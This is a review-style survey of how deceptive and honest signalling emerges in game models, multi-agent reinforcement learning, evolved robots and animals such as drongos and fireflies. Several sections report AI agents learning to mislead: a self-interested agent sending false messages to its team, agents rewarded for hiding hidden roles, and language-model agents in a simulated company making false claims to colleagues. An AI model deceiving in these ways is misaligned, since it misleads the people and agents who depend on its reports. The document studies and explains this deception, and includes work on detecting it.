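*Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) shows how different the result can be when receivers are free to opt out. It tests Krebs and Dawkins's prediction that conflict leads to ever costlier signals and common interest to cheap ones. In the basic game, only the sender knows whether a state is high or low. The sender can signal and the receiver can respond, each at a cost to its own payoff. Apart from that cost, a response raises or lowers the players' payoffs only when the state is high. The receiver gets no reward just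 for guessing the state correctly, so it can respond always or never if that gives it the highest payoff.

Signalling evolved in Noble's models only when it benefited both sides. When it evolved in the basic game, senders used the two cheapest signals, and no costly arms race began. In a more complex simulation, with continuously variable signals and response thresholds, signals became cheaper as the two sides' interests became more clearly aligned. Noble concludes that Krebs and Dawkins were partly right. Conflict therefore produces an arms race like the one in the Signification Game only if the receiver has a reason to keep responding, such as genuine stimuli that it can't distinguish from the sender's signals.

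The same point holds in another game with opposed interests. In *When Less is More* (2025), a sender sees the result of a coin toss, reports it truthfully or falsely, and gains only if the receiver guesses wrong. The paper suggests that a variant could represent an edible butterfly that resembles a poisonous one. That variant is a different problem because a bird that ignores wing patterns will sometimes eat poison, whereas a receiver who ignores reports about the coin can guess just as well.

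### How one mechanism serves cooperation and deceit

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, give a formula for a receiver who cannot tell where a signal came from. Let z be a fact that matters to the receiver, m a signal, and S the event that the signal came from an outside source and not from another agent. The probability of the fact after the signal is then

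P(z | m) = P(z | m, S) P(S) + P(z | m, not S) P(not S)

Suppose food is equally likely to be in any of five places and gives off a different sound in each. The sender can make the same five sounds but so far picks them at random. Half of the sounds the receiver hears come from the food and half from the sender. After any sound, the chance that the food is in the matching place is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. The receiver's chance of finding the food by guessing is only 0.2, so it should follow the sounds even though half of them are random.

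The formula is exact only when both sources are equally likely to produce the signal. If the sender chose among ten sounds, five of which the food never makes, hearing one of the food's sounds would be evidence that the food made it. The correct weight is P(S | m), which would be 2/3 here, and the chance of finding the food would rise to 0.73.

Once the receiver follows the sounds, the sender can direct it. If the sender gains when the receiver finds food, it learns to make the sound for the right place. The chance of finding food then rises from 0.6 to 1, and the receiver has even more reason to respond. If the sender gains by keeping the receiver away, it makes the sound for a wrong place, and the chance falls to 0.5, which is still much better than guessing. If the sender always misleads, the receiver still gains from following the sounds as long as fewer than 80% of them come from the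 sender.

The sender's aims do not appear in the formula or affect how the receiver first learns to respond. They matter only later, when they determine how accurate the sender's own signals are. A deceiver depends on the outside source, because without it the receiver would have no reason to respond. Cooperating agents no longer need the source once they have a reliable code of their own, as happened in the Signification Game.

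### Getting cooperation started

Cope and McBurney studied the cooperative case. Even agents that want the same thing may never stop babbling if they start without a code, because neither gains by changing alone. Useful sounds from outside break this deadlock because the receiver learns to respond to them, which gives the sender a reason to choose its signals carefully.

The same outside signals can help even when one process optimises both agents together. Suppose the sender can either signal or do other work worth u to the team, and the team earns 1 if the receiver correctly guesses which of N facts is true. If the sender never signals, the team earns u + 1/N on average. Cope and McBurney prove that a signalling strategy can displace never signalling only if the receiver's guesses after a signal are right with probability greater than u + 1/N.

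With u = 0.5 and five facts, the threshold is 0.7. Perfect signalling would earn 1, but a half-learned code that is right 50% of the time does worse than silence. An optimiser that keeps only the better strategy at each step therefore can't reach the good code through small improvements and needs a larger jump.

Outside signals make the jump more likely because the receiver already has a distinct response to each signal. Cope and McBurney compare two populations in which a mutation of the necessary size occurs with probability p. A single mutation in the sender is enough if the receiver already has these responses, but a receiver that acts at random must mutate in the right way at the same time. With p = 0.01 and five possible responses, the two mutations together are at most 1/500 as likely as the sender's mutation alone.

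The simulation tested the idea in a grid world where two agents had to stand on the same square to collect a resource. Each resource gave a reward of 10, each step without one gave a reward of -0.1, and a game lasted 50 steps. Resources sometimes gave off signals that nearby agents could detect. Agents could also signal, but not in the same step as moving. Agents could tell the direction of a signal but not its source.

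In the first experiment, agents evolved on a 5 × 5 grid. They could copy the resource's signal in ten runs but not in the other ten. Seven runs failed in each group, so the ability to copy did not increase the number that succeeded. Among the successful runs, agents that could copy did better, but there were only three such runs in each group.

They then trained agents by reinforcement learning on a 10 × 10 grid, where resources had five signals. Agents could copy all five, only one or none. All ten runs in each group succeeded and had these rewards after five million steps.

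| Resource signals that agents could copy | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

Agents that could copy all the signals improved first but ended with the lowest average. Agents that could copy only one signal ended clearly ahead of them. The comparison with agents that could copy none is much less certain, because the results without copying varied so widely. Copying made results more consistent, but the best runs without it ended well above the runs with full copying.

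In the runs with one shared signal, agents copied it much more often at about the time their rewards began to rise, and less often once the rewards levelled off. Cope and McBurney infer that copying helps communication begin but makes it harder to refine. Neither agent is trying to deceive the other, but a receiver that hears the shared signal still can't tell whether it comes from food or from its partner. Both agents gain when the partner uses a signal of its own, whereas a deceiver would lose by doing so, because a receiver that could identify its signals would stop following them.

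### When the receiver recognises a drawing

Senders must also be able to make replicas. Spiegel and colleagues replaced the digits with greyscale photographs of ten kinds of object, including palm trees, spiders, dolphins and rockets. Senders could not draw anything that a receiver would take for a photograph, even with three curves instead of two. The researchers use the term "signification gap" for this distance between what a sender can produce and what a receiver reacts to, which limits both deceivers and cooperators.

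To get across the gap, they let receivers know which images were drawings and gave the agents a way to reason about each other's drawing and perception. Let fᵢ(s) be the strength with which drawing s triggers an agent's recognition of object i. The sender favours drawings with a high value of

fᵢ(s) / Σ fⱼ(s), summing over all other objects j

The agents can't inspect each other's networks, so each uses its own as a stand-in. Suppose one drawing triggers "tree" at 0.5 and "spider" at 0.4, and another triggers them at 0.3 and 0.05. If no other object is involved, the first scores 1.25 and the second scores 6. The sender picks the second, which looks less like a tree but is harder to confuse with a spider. This choice probably also lowers the receiver's interpretation entropy, although the formula contains no entropy term.

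The receiver reverses this reasoning with Bayes' theorem and corrects for objects that are hard to draw. It divides by how strongly drawings trigger each object on average. If the average is 0.05 for trees and 0.4 for spiders, the correction favours trees by a factor of eight. The correction was needed because, at least at first, almost every drawing looked like a spider to the agent the researchers examined.

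In *A Grounded and Naturalistic Approach to Language Invention* (Spiegel, writing as superspeeg, 2025), agents that reasoned in this way communicated successfully at high rates within 300 epochs, while agents that did not struggled for thousands of epochs.

The experiment measured whether receivers understood what a drawing referred to, not whether they should believe it. A receiver that mistakes a drawing for a real object has already been deceived. If it instead recognises the drawing as a message, it can ask why the sender would want it to act, as the buyer can with the seller's "good", so even a perfectly clear message can fail to get the response the sender wants.

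## Simulations in which agents hide their aims or mislead a team

Senders in the Signification Game benefited from low interpretation entropy, because a confident receiver was more useful to them. When the receiver would use the sender's true aim against it, the sender benefits from keeping the receiver uncertain. Someone who loves a house does better to look bored during the viewing, because an owner who notices the enthusiasm will ask for a higher price. Keeping quiet may not be enough, since actions are signals too, including which houses a buyer visits and which they skip.

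### A buyer whose choices reveal its tastes

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) turns this problem into a three-stage game in which the buyer is now the sender and the seller is the receiver.

1. An apple and an orange lie in opposite directions. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, gaining the fruit's value minus the distance walked.
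2. The seller, who knows both distances but not what the buyer likes, sees the choice and sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer buys one fruit and gains its value minus its price. The seller earns the price.

The values of the two fruits always add up to 10, and so do the distances and the prices. One number therefore describes each pair: r is the apple's value to the buyer, and d is the distance to it. At first the seller considers every r from 0 to 10 equally likely.

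Like players in a level-k model, each agent stops reasoning at a fixed depth, and it assumes that the other stops exactly one level lower. The buyer at the lowest level, −1, doesn't think about the seller at all. It walks to the apple with probability

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(r − d)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The seller at level 0 knows this formula and applies Bayes' theorem to it. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least about 8 and asks for slightly less than that.

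The level 1 buyer simulates this seller before moving. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. For simplicity, assume also that buyers never make mistakes. A naive buyer would then walk to the orange only if it valued oranges at more than 9. After seeing that choice, the seller can charge 9 for an orange and be sure of a sale. If the buyer takes the apple, the seller learns only that the buyer values the apple at more than 1. A price of m then sells the apple with probability (10 − m)/9, so expected income from the apple is highest at m = 5. The seller charges 5 for the orange as well.

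| First choice | Gain from first fruit | Price of orange | Gain from buying orange | Buyer's total | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Apple | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

The buyer eats a fruit it dislikes in order to get a cheap orange later. It gains 3 and the seller loses 4. The difference of 1 is lost because the buyer ate a fruit it didn't prefer.

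In the simulations of Alon and colleagues, the level-1 buyer always took the apple when it was within about 2 steps. At other distances it distorted its choices more subtly. When the apple was 7 steps away, a naive buyer began to prefer it once r passed 7, but the level-1 buyer didn't take it until r was about 7.5. A level-1 buyer with r = 7.3 therefore took the orange, which led the seller to overestimate its liking for oranges and made the apple cheaper.

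Mutual information measures how much these choices reveal. A naive buyer who makes no mistakes takes the orange with probability d/10, and its choice conveys the entropy of that probability, which is 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away. The next table gives the same calculation for the two distances above.

| Distance to apple | Naive buyer | Level-1 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
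| 7 | 0.88 bits | 0.81 bits |

A naive buyer's choice is less informative when the buyer occasionally makes mistakes. Alon and colleagues' curves for such buyers have the same shape as those for buyers who make no mistakes, with the level-1 buyer hiding most when one fruit is close. At a distance of 7 it hides very little, but it still profits because the seller misreads its choice. A successful deception can therefore come with only a small drop in mutual information.

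### The seller becomes sceptical

The level-2 seller expects this behaviour. When the apple is 1 step away, the seller knows that the buyer would take it whatever the buyer's tastes, so the seller's beliefs don't change. The level-0 seller in the worked round shifts its beliefs by 0.15 bits after the same choice, although the choice contains no information about the buyer's tastes. Alon and colleagues measure scepticism by the distance between the receiver's beliefs before and after a signal.

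A sceptical seller can avoid drawing false conclusions, but it lacks the evidence that the buyer no longer supplies. With no information, its best price in the worked round is still 5, compared with the 9 it could charge a naive buyer who loved oranges.

The buyer's walk still conveys some honest information because walking, unlike cheap talk, takes effort. A level-1 buyer goes to the more distant fruit only if it likes that fruit a great deal, so the sceptical seller treats a long walk as strong evidence of that preference.

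The level-3 buyer knows that the seller is sceptical and can do little more to deceive it. It behaves much like the level-1 buyer, because the seller would otherwise overcharge it for its favourite fruit, and it adds small distortions only when the distances are nearly equal. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like this one. However, prices and distances must each add up to 10, which leaves both sides few options, so a game with more options might let the contest continue through more levels.

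### Scepticism towards the wrong partner

A sceptical receiver does well against the deceiver it expects but can misjudge a simpler partner. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game in which a sender offers a receiver part of 1 unit of money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects an offer, neither gets anything that round.

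The simplest senders either make random offers or bargain, starting at zero and offering more only after a rejection. A level 0 receiver tries to tell which kind it faces. It rejects low offers from a bargainer to push later offers up, but accepts any profitable offer from a random sender, which it can't influence. A level 1 sender exploits this by opening with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4. No bargainer starts that high, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers to the minimum, and the receiver keeps accepting.

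A level-2 receiver sees through the trick and sometimes responds deceptively itself, rejecting low offers to seem more demanding than it is. But it needs 5 rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with 2 for the level-0 receiver. It does even worse against a simple bargainer. Low opening offers don't match what it expects from a cunning sender, so it mistakes the bargainer for a random sender, accepts the offers, and never learns that rejecting them would have led to higher ones. Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, though their evidence comes from simulated agents, not patients.

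Receivers may not need to match a deceiver's depth of reasoning to resist it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives a level-0 receiver an alarm that checks whether its partner's behaviour matches what it expected. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers, so under Bayes' theorem a run of low offers never counts against the sender being random. The alarm can still detect the run because it looks unlike typical random offers and pays less than the receiver predicted. Without the alarm, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to. With it, the receiver stops trusting its own model when the mismatch grows and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on. The threat alone can deter the sender, and outcomes became more equal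 both in this game and in one with fully opposed interests. A sender that knows about the alarm can try to stay just below its threshold, but this limits how much it can take.

### One self-interested agent on a shared channel

These agents all begin with a model of the other side. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave their agents no such model. They took a team that communicated over a learned channel and replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward.

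The agents moved around a grid and could see only their immediate surroundings. Each used a neural network to turn what it saw into a list of numbers, and passed this on to agents within range. There were three tasks:

- In the coverage task, six agents explored a map with obstacles, and each earned a point for entering a cell that nobody had visited.
- The split-map task was similar, but only cells beyond a wall with a single gap counted.
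- In the path-planning task, 16 agents walked to separate goals and earned a point for each step spent there. No two could occupy the same cell.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to maximise its total reward. They then trained the self-interested newcomer while keeping the other agents' networks fixed. The training rule calculated how changes in the newcomer's messages would alter the other agents' actions, and favoured changes that raised the newcomer's own reward. They did not reward it for sending false information. In a comparison run, the newcomer could receive messages but not send any. Finally, they resumed training the team with the newcomer present. The table shows the average reward per agent.

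| | Coverage | Split map | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Newcomer, unable to send | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Rest of team, newcomer unable to send | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Newcomer, able to send | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Rest of team, newcomer able to send | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Newcomer after team adapts | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Rest of team after adapting | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

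Sending messages raised the newcomer's reward by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. The other agents earned about a third less than the original team in the first two tasks and 69% less in path planning. The newcomer gained little of what the others lost in path planning. Its reward was only 8.6 above the original average, while the combined reward of all 16 agents fell from about 466 to 171.

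Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its message. This worked for the cooperative agents, but from the newcomer's messages the network reconstructed cells that the newcomer had not covered, or a goal that it did not have. The newcomer's teammates still read messages in the old way, and a second analysis of what they had pieced together from all their messages found that their picture of the explored area had become false. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the poor reconstructions, that the newcomer had invented a private code.

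Once the others could learn again, they regained 91% to 96% of the original team's average reward, and the newcomer earned less than it had when it could not send at all. The others learned scepticism from experience, without explicitly reasoning about the newcomer's motives. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together for later work, so the recovery shows only that a team can defend itself against one liar whose behaviour is fixed. Unlike the sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the newcomer had no chance to invent new lies in response.

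Competition for resources was also necessary. When the researchers put the newcomer alone on one side of a wall and the team on the other, being able to send messages made no difference to anyone's reward. The newcomer was just as selfish as before, but it had nothing to gain from misleading the others.

### A reward for causing false beliefs

In games with secret roles, agents reveal their roles through their actions even when they have no message channel. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) presents such a game, called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green lumberjack earns points for cutting down trees. Only red can see other players' roles, so the blue soldiers have to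 cooperate without knowing which of their companions is the assassin.

Aitchison and colleagues paid the red player a bonus for misleading others about its role. For an action a, they calculate

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ π_z(a) P(z), summing over all roles z

where π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take the action, and P(z) is the probability that the observer currently gives that role. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's estimate that the player is red is multiplied by ρ. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive when the action makes red look less likely.

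Suppose an observer thinks a player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. If red players would shoot in this situation with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, shooting gives ρ = 2.8. The observer's probability for red rises to 0.56, and the bonus is about −1.0 in natural logarithms. If red would cut a tree with probability 0.1, green with 0.8 and blue with 0.05, cutting the tree gives ρ = 0.48. The probability for red falls to about 0.1, and the bonus is 0.74. An observer who already knows the role can't be misled, so ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero.

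During training, red had to estimate what the observer believed and what it knew about red's situation. Shooting towards the unseen general looks suspicious only to someone who thinks red knows the general is there. A separate network learned to make these estimates, using the other agents' actual predictions as its training targets. The researchers discarded this network after training.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus and four without. Blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. A blue player who knew only how many players had each role would average 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the margins of error on the two averages are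 0.08 and 0.07, and 0.659 lies within both.

The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21 against opponents drawn from all eight groups. A score of −10 means blue rescued the general, so red still lost most of the time. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive red players but did equally well in the end.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) retested the bonus and found that agents trained with it did worse than agents trained on the game's reward alone. The paper proposed an alternative that treats the observers' beliefs as part of the situation. A network learns from the game's reward which beliefs are worth causing, and the agent then favours actions that lead towards those beliefs a few steps later. The agent may therefore learn to conceal its role from opponents but reveal it to allies. The next table gives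 win rates with standard errors in Rescue the General and in Avalon, where two of the five players are hidden spies who sabotage the team's missions.

| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| With deception bonus | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| Belief shaping, 3 steps ahead | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| Belief shaping, 1 step ahead, separate model of each observer | not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 |

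Only the last figure clearly differs from the result of ordinary training. Agents trained with the bonus did worse in both games, but by little more than the margin of error. Sane and colleagues suggest that these agents act so cautiously at every step that others notice. In Avalon, a simpler possible reason is that a bonus for misleading every observer also rewards a spy for misleading the other spy. The agents in all these tests had trained alongside their opponents and may not do as well against unfamiliar ones.

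### How much the designers built in

Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive, perhaps because deception was worth too little to them or was too hard to discover by trial and error. The green player had no bonus either, but it gradually learned to hide its role. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red began to pose as green, blue became hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, red's deception gave green, an uninvolved player, a reason to deceive as well.

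Alon's buyer and seller were rewarded only for fruit and money, not for deception or scepticism. But the researchers chose each agent's level of reasoning and gave it an accurate procedure for simulating an opponent one level down. The results show what a reasoner of that depth would do when interests conflict, but not whether an ordinary learner would reach that depth, and each extra level multiplies the computation needed. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) also imposes the level of reasoning, in this case on models that process images and text. At level 0 the agent can't deceive, by design, and at level 1 it misdirects a competitor with inverted cues. Comparing these levels can't show whether an agent would have thought of deceiving by itself.

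In Blumenkamp and Prorok's simulation, a newcomer learned to mislead a team without built-in deep reasoning or a reward for lying. Its training rule could trace the effect of each message through its teammates' networks, which deceivers outside a simulation can rarely do. The team had also learned to trust every message and could not learn to stop.

### Withholding, distortion and false signals

A sender can leave a fact out, distort it, or replace it with a false one. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learners. In dissimulation, an agent chooses actions that would suit several possible goals. In simulation, it acts as if it had a goal that it doesn't have.

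The buyer in Alon's game can't stay silent, so it withholds information by making the same choice whatever its tastes. When the apple is close, this choice misleads a naive seller but only leaves a sceptical one uninformed. Mutual information alone therefore can't show whether the signal is false, because that depends on who receives it. Alon and colleagues also measure the distance between the buyer's actual policy and the one the seller attributes to it. This distance was large for the naive seller and much smaller for the sceptical one.

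In Rescue the General, agents get a bonus for misleading the observer but not for concealment alone, because the bonus is zero when an action gives the observer no information. The bonus doesn't distinguish between confusing the observer and convincing it of one particular false role.

Distortion is easiest to see when messages contain numbers. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew the value of each cell in a grid and reported the values to a partner, which then chose a cell. The first agent usually changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2. These changes kept the reports believable but altered which cells the partner preferred, so the first agent could take the better ones for itself.

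The shared-channel experiment most clearly separates the effects of false signals from those of withholding information, because the researchers ran it with and without the newcomer's messages. The newcomer's lies hurt the others far more than its enforced silence did. The experiment did not test voluntary silence, which evolved robots have also learned.

In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), language-model agents assign work to four colleagues in a simulated company. Two of the agents learn from private messages that the employee they represent refuses to work with a man called Bob because of his harassment, and that this is confidential. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent that knows the reason can withhold it, disclose it, give up and accept the assignment, make a claim that its own information contradicts, or present another true fact as the real reason. The paper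 labels each of these responses separately.

Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the assignment with Bob, and 107 of these made false claims or passed off another fact as their reason. Nobody had told them to deceive, rewarded them for it or given them a procedure for modelling the others. But the researchers had designed the task so that no agent could be honest, keep the secret and get what its employee wanted. Firmer instructions to protect confidences reduced disclosure, from 71% with no such instruction to 1% with the strongest.

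## Evolved robots and animals

Agents can evolve to hide information or send false signals, without learning during their own lives, if variants that do so leave more descendants. Researchers can follow this process from the first generation in robots whose controllers evolve in a simulation, which is rarely possible with animals.

### Robots among food and poison

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres across. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost one if it was on the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the other robots, without penalty. A robot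 that attracted others to the food could lose its place there, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Each robot's genome set the 30 connection weights of a small neural network, which steered the robot and controlled its light. The weights were random at first and never changed during a robot's life. In each of 500 generations, the program selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and mutated their genomes. Colonies contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the best fifth of all individuals or the members of the best fifth of colonies. The researchers ran each combination of colony type and selection method 20 times and compared it with colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

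| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Where robots lit up | Colony score compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | best colonies | near food or near poison | higher |
| Clones | best individuals | near food or near poison | higher |
| Unrelated | best colonies | near food or near poison | higher |
| Unrelated | best individuals | away from food | lower |

Honest signals evolved when the robots in a group were clones, when selection acted on whole colonies, or both. A robot that guided a clone to food helped a copy of its own genome, and under colony selection it helped the group on which its own reproduction depended. Without either condition, a robot that revealed the food helped only its rivals.

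With clones and colony selection, robots in 12 runs evolved a food code, lighting up near the food and approaching blue light. In the other eight they evolved a poison code, lighting up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food code scored 259.6 on average and the poison code 197.0, yet no run switched codes in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signals or only the responses would have destroyed the code. In the other two cooperative treatments, robots with the poison code used it much less consistently, lighting up near the poison 18% or 24% of the time, compared with 82% with clones and colony selection. Four of those runs switched to the food code, presumably because abandoning a less consistent code reduced performance less.

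Unrelated robots under individual selection lit up away from the food in all 20 runs, but in 17 of them they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved early, when robots flashed at random. Robots gathered at the food, so blue light was brightest there and following it led robots to food. Lighting up elsewhere could then draw rivals away. Attraction to the light declined over the last 200 generations, which fits this account. Every robot both sent and received signals, and on average these robots did worse than robots with no lights.

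Relatedness has a similar effect in bacteria that coordinate by releasing signal molecules. In the selection experiment in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (2015), populations that evolved at lower relatedness showed less activity in a gene involved in making the signal.

### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied unrelated robots under individual selection more closely. They first forced the robots to flash at random, half of the time. Blue light still came to indicate food, because robots that had found food stayed near it. Krebs and Dawkins's mind-readers exploit this kind of by-product.

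To measure the information in the light, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them by the amount of blue light. They then recorded how often the food lay in each rank before the robot reached it. If H is the entropy of those four proportions, the index is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max

It is 0 if the light says nothing about the direction of the food and 1 if it always identifies it.

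In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, about the value it would have if the food were in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time. Robots then began to light up less, especially near the food, and the index fell steeply until about generation 46. But it never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end of the experiment.

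Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that concealment weakens the pressure to conceal. Lighting up near food hurts a robot only if the light attracts others. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that still lit up lost little. Selection against such robots then became too weak to remove all the variants that mutation kept producing. The direct evidence for this is modest. The pressure to stay dark near food tended to rise with the robots' attraction to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

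Robots at the end of the experiment varied widely, as expected under weak selection. About 62% never lit up near food, while 11% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, although the average robot approached it.

When the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, robots lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%. But they also became better at finding food, so more of them gathered there and their light revealed as much about its location as before.

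Robots that merely tend to stay dark near food will still reveal its location, because so many of them gather there. The food area covered 2.4% of the arena, so if robots spend half their time in it, they are about 40 times as dense there as elsewhere. By this rough calculation, each robot would have to light up only a fortieth as often near food as elsewhere to make the two areas equally bright.

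These results also complicate the description of the earlier robots as deceptive. In the 2009 experiment the light still pointed weakly towards the food, so the robots were mostly withholding information rather than sending false signals.

Controlling one channel may not be enough, since receivers can use anything that varies with the facts. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) evolved pairs of agents that both benefited when the receiver reached food. The sender could vary the strength of a signal while both were in a nest, but none of the 40 populations evolved to use this. Receivers instead relied on when the sender arrived or how long it stayed, which already depended on the distance to the food. When the researchers fixed the sender's movements, a code based on signal strength did evolve and worked better,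 but it took 42 times as many generations to appear.

### False alarms, false mates and false warnings

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, follows pied babblers and meerkats around the Kalahari Desert and calls when it sees a predator. The other animals flee to cover, and because the drongo is on guard, they can spend more time looking for food. But when one of them finds something large to eat, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food the animal drops. According to *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014), theft supplies 23% of a drongo's food by weight. An earlier study that National Geographic described in *The bird that cries hawk* found that about half of the thefts involved a false alarm, so food stolen using false alarms makes up less than 23% of the diet.

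Drongos have used at least 51 kinds of call in false alarms, 45 of which imitate other species. Flower and colleagues played recordings to babblers that were handling food. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after an imitation of a starling's or a babbler's alarm than after a drongo's own alarm. They responded less when they heard the same call for the third time, but not when the third call was of a different kind. In the wild, drongos changed their call in 74% of repeated attempts on the same target. They were more likely to change after a failure, and those that did so were more likely to succeed, though these two findings are only just significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.045).

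Female predatory fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of another species as those males' own females would, then try to eat the males that approach. Some prey also provide defensive chemicals that the females can't make themselves. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of such females in a Mexican forest. In 83 of these, a female exchanged signals with at least one male, but only nine ended in a capture. James Lloyd had earlier found capture rates from 4% to 54% for another *Photuris* species, depending on the prey.

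A male that ignored every female-like flash would be safe from *Photuris* but would never mate. The males that Maquitico and colleagues saw were cautious. They often hovered within a metre of the predator for several minutes, and dropped suddenly when she came close. The researchers say that males approach females of their own species more directly, though this comparison rests on informal observation. They also suggest that prey face stronger selection than predators, because a male dies if he is caught, while a female only misses a meal if her hunt fails.

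The third deception protects its sender. Some tiger moths taste bad and answer a bat's sonar with ultrasonic clicks. Field research has confirmed that the clicks serve as a warning in nature, according to Wake Forest University. In *Acoustic mimicry in a predator–prey interaction*, Barber and Conner (2007) let ten young bats hunt toxic clicking moths and silent edible ones for five nights. The bats learned to avoid the clicking moths. The researchers then replaced the toxic moths with an edible species that also clicks. Seven bats mostly avoided the new moths too, losing safe meals, while the other three learned that they were edible. When the toxic species returned, those three bats avoided it almost completely, so they had learned to tell the two species apart.

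To check that the sounds were responsible, Barber and Conner removed the edible moths' clicking organs. The seven bats that had been fooled then caught and ate all of these moths.

### How common can false signals become?

Receivers respond to these signals because the honest versions are worth responding to, just as real digits kept receivers responding in the Signification Game. As copies become more common, the signal becomes less reliable, and eventually receivers do better to ignore it.

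Suppose a babbler loses one meal when it flees from any alarm, and loses the equivalent of ten meals on average when it ignores a true alarm, allowing for the chance of being killed. If drongos give n false alarms for every true one, an alarm is true with probability 1/(n + 1), so a babbler that ignores an alarm loses an average of 10/(n + 1) meals. Suppose also that a drongo gains one meal from every false alarm that works.

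| False alarms per true alarm | Chance that an alarm is true | Cost of ignoring it, in meals | Babbler's best response | Meals stolen per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | flee | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | flee | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.0 | flee | 4 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.1 | flee | 8 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.8 | ignore | 0 |

The drongos' food intake rises with the number of false alarms until there are nine for every true one, then collapses. Real babblers respond less and less instead of stopping all at once, so the decline would be more gradual.

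The example shows that how common deception can become depends on how much a mistake harms the receiver, although biologists often say that deception must stay rare. Here false alarms can outnumber true ones by eight to one. If ignoring a true alarm were only as harmful as losing two meals, false alarms would have to be less common than true ones. A bat can drop a toxic moth after biting it, so edible moths that mimic toxic ones should lose their protection at a lower frequency than the one at which false alarms stop working.

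Drongos can give more false alarms by imitating other species, because a drongo that copies a starling's alarm also draws on the trust that real starlings have earned. If babblers judged each kind of call separately and five species each gave one true alarm, drongos could spread up to 45 false alarms across the five calls before babblers would benefit from ignoring those calls. Flower and colleagues caution that victims might eventually stop responding to any of a drongo's calls, or learn to recognise the individual bird.

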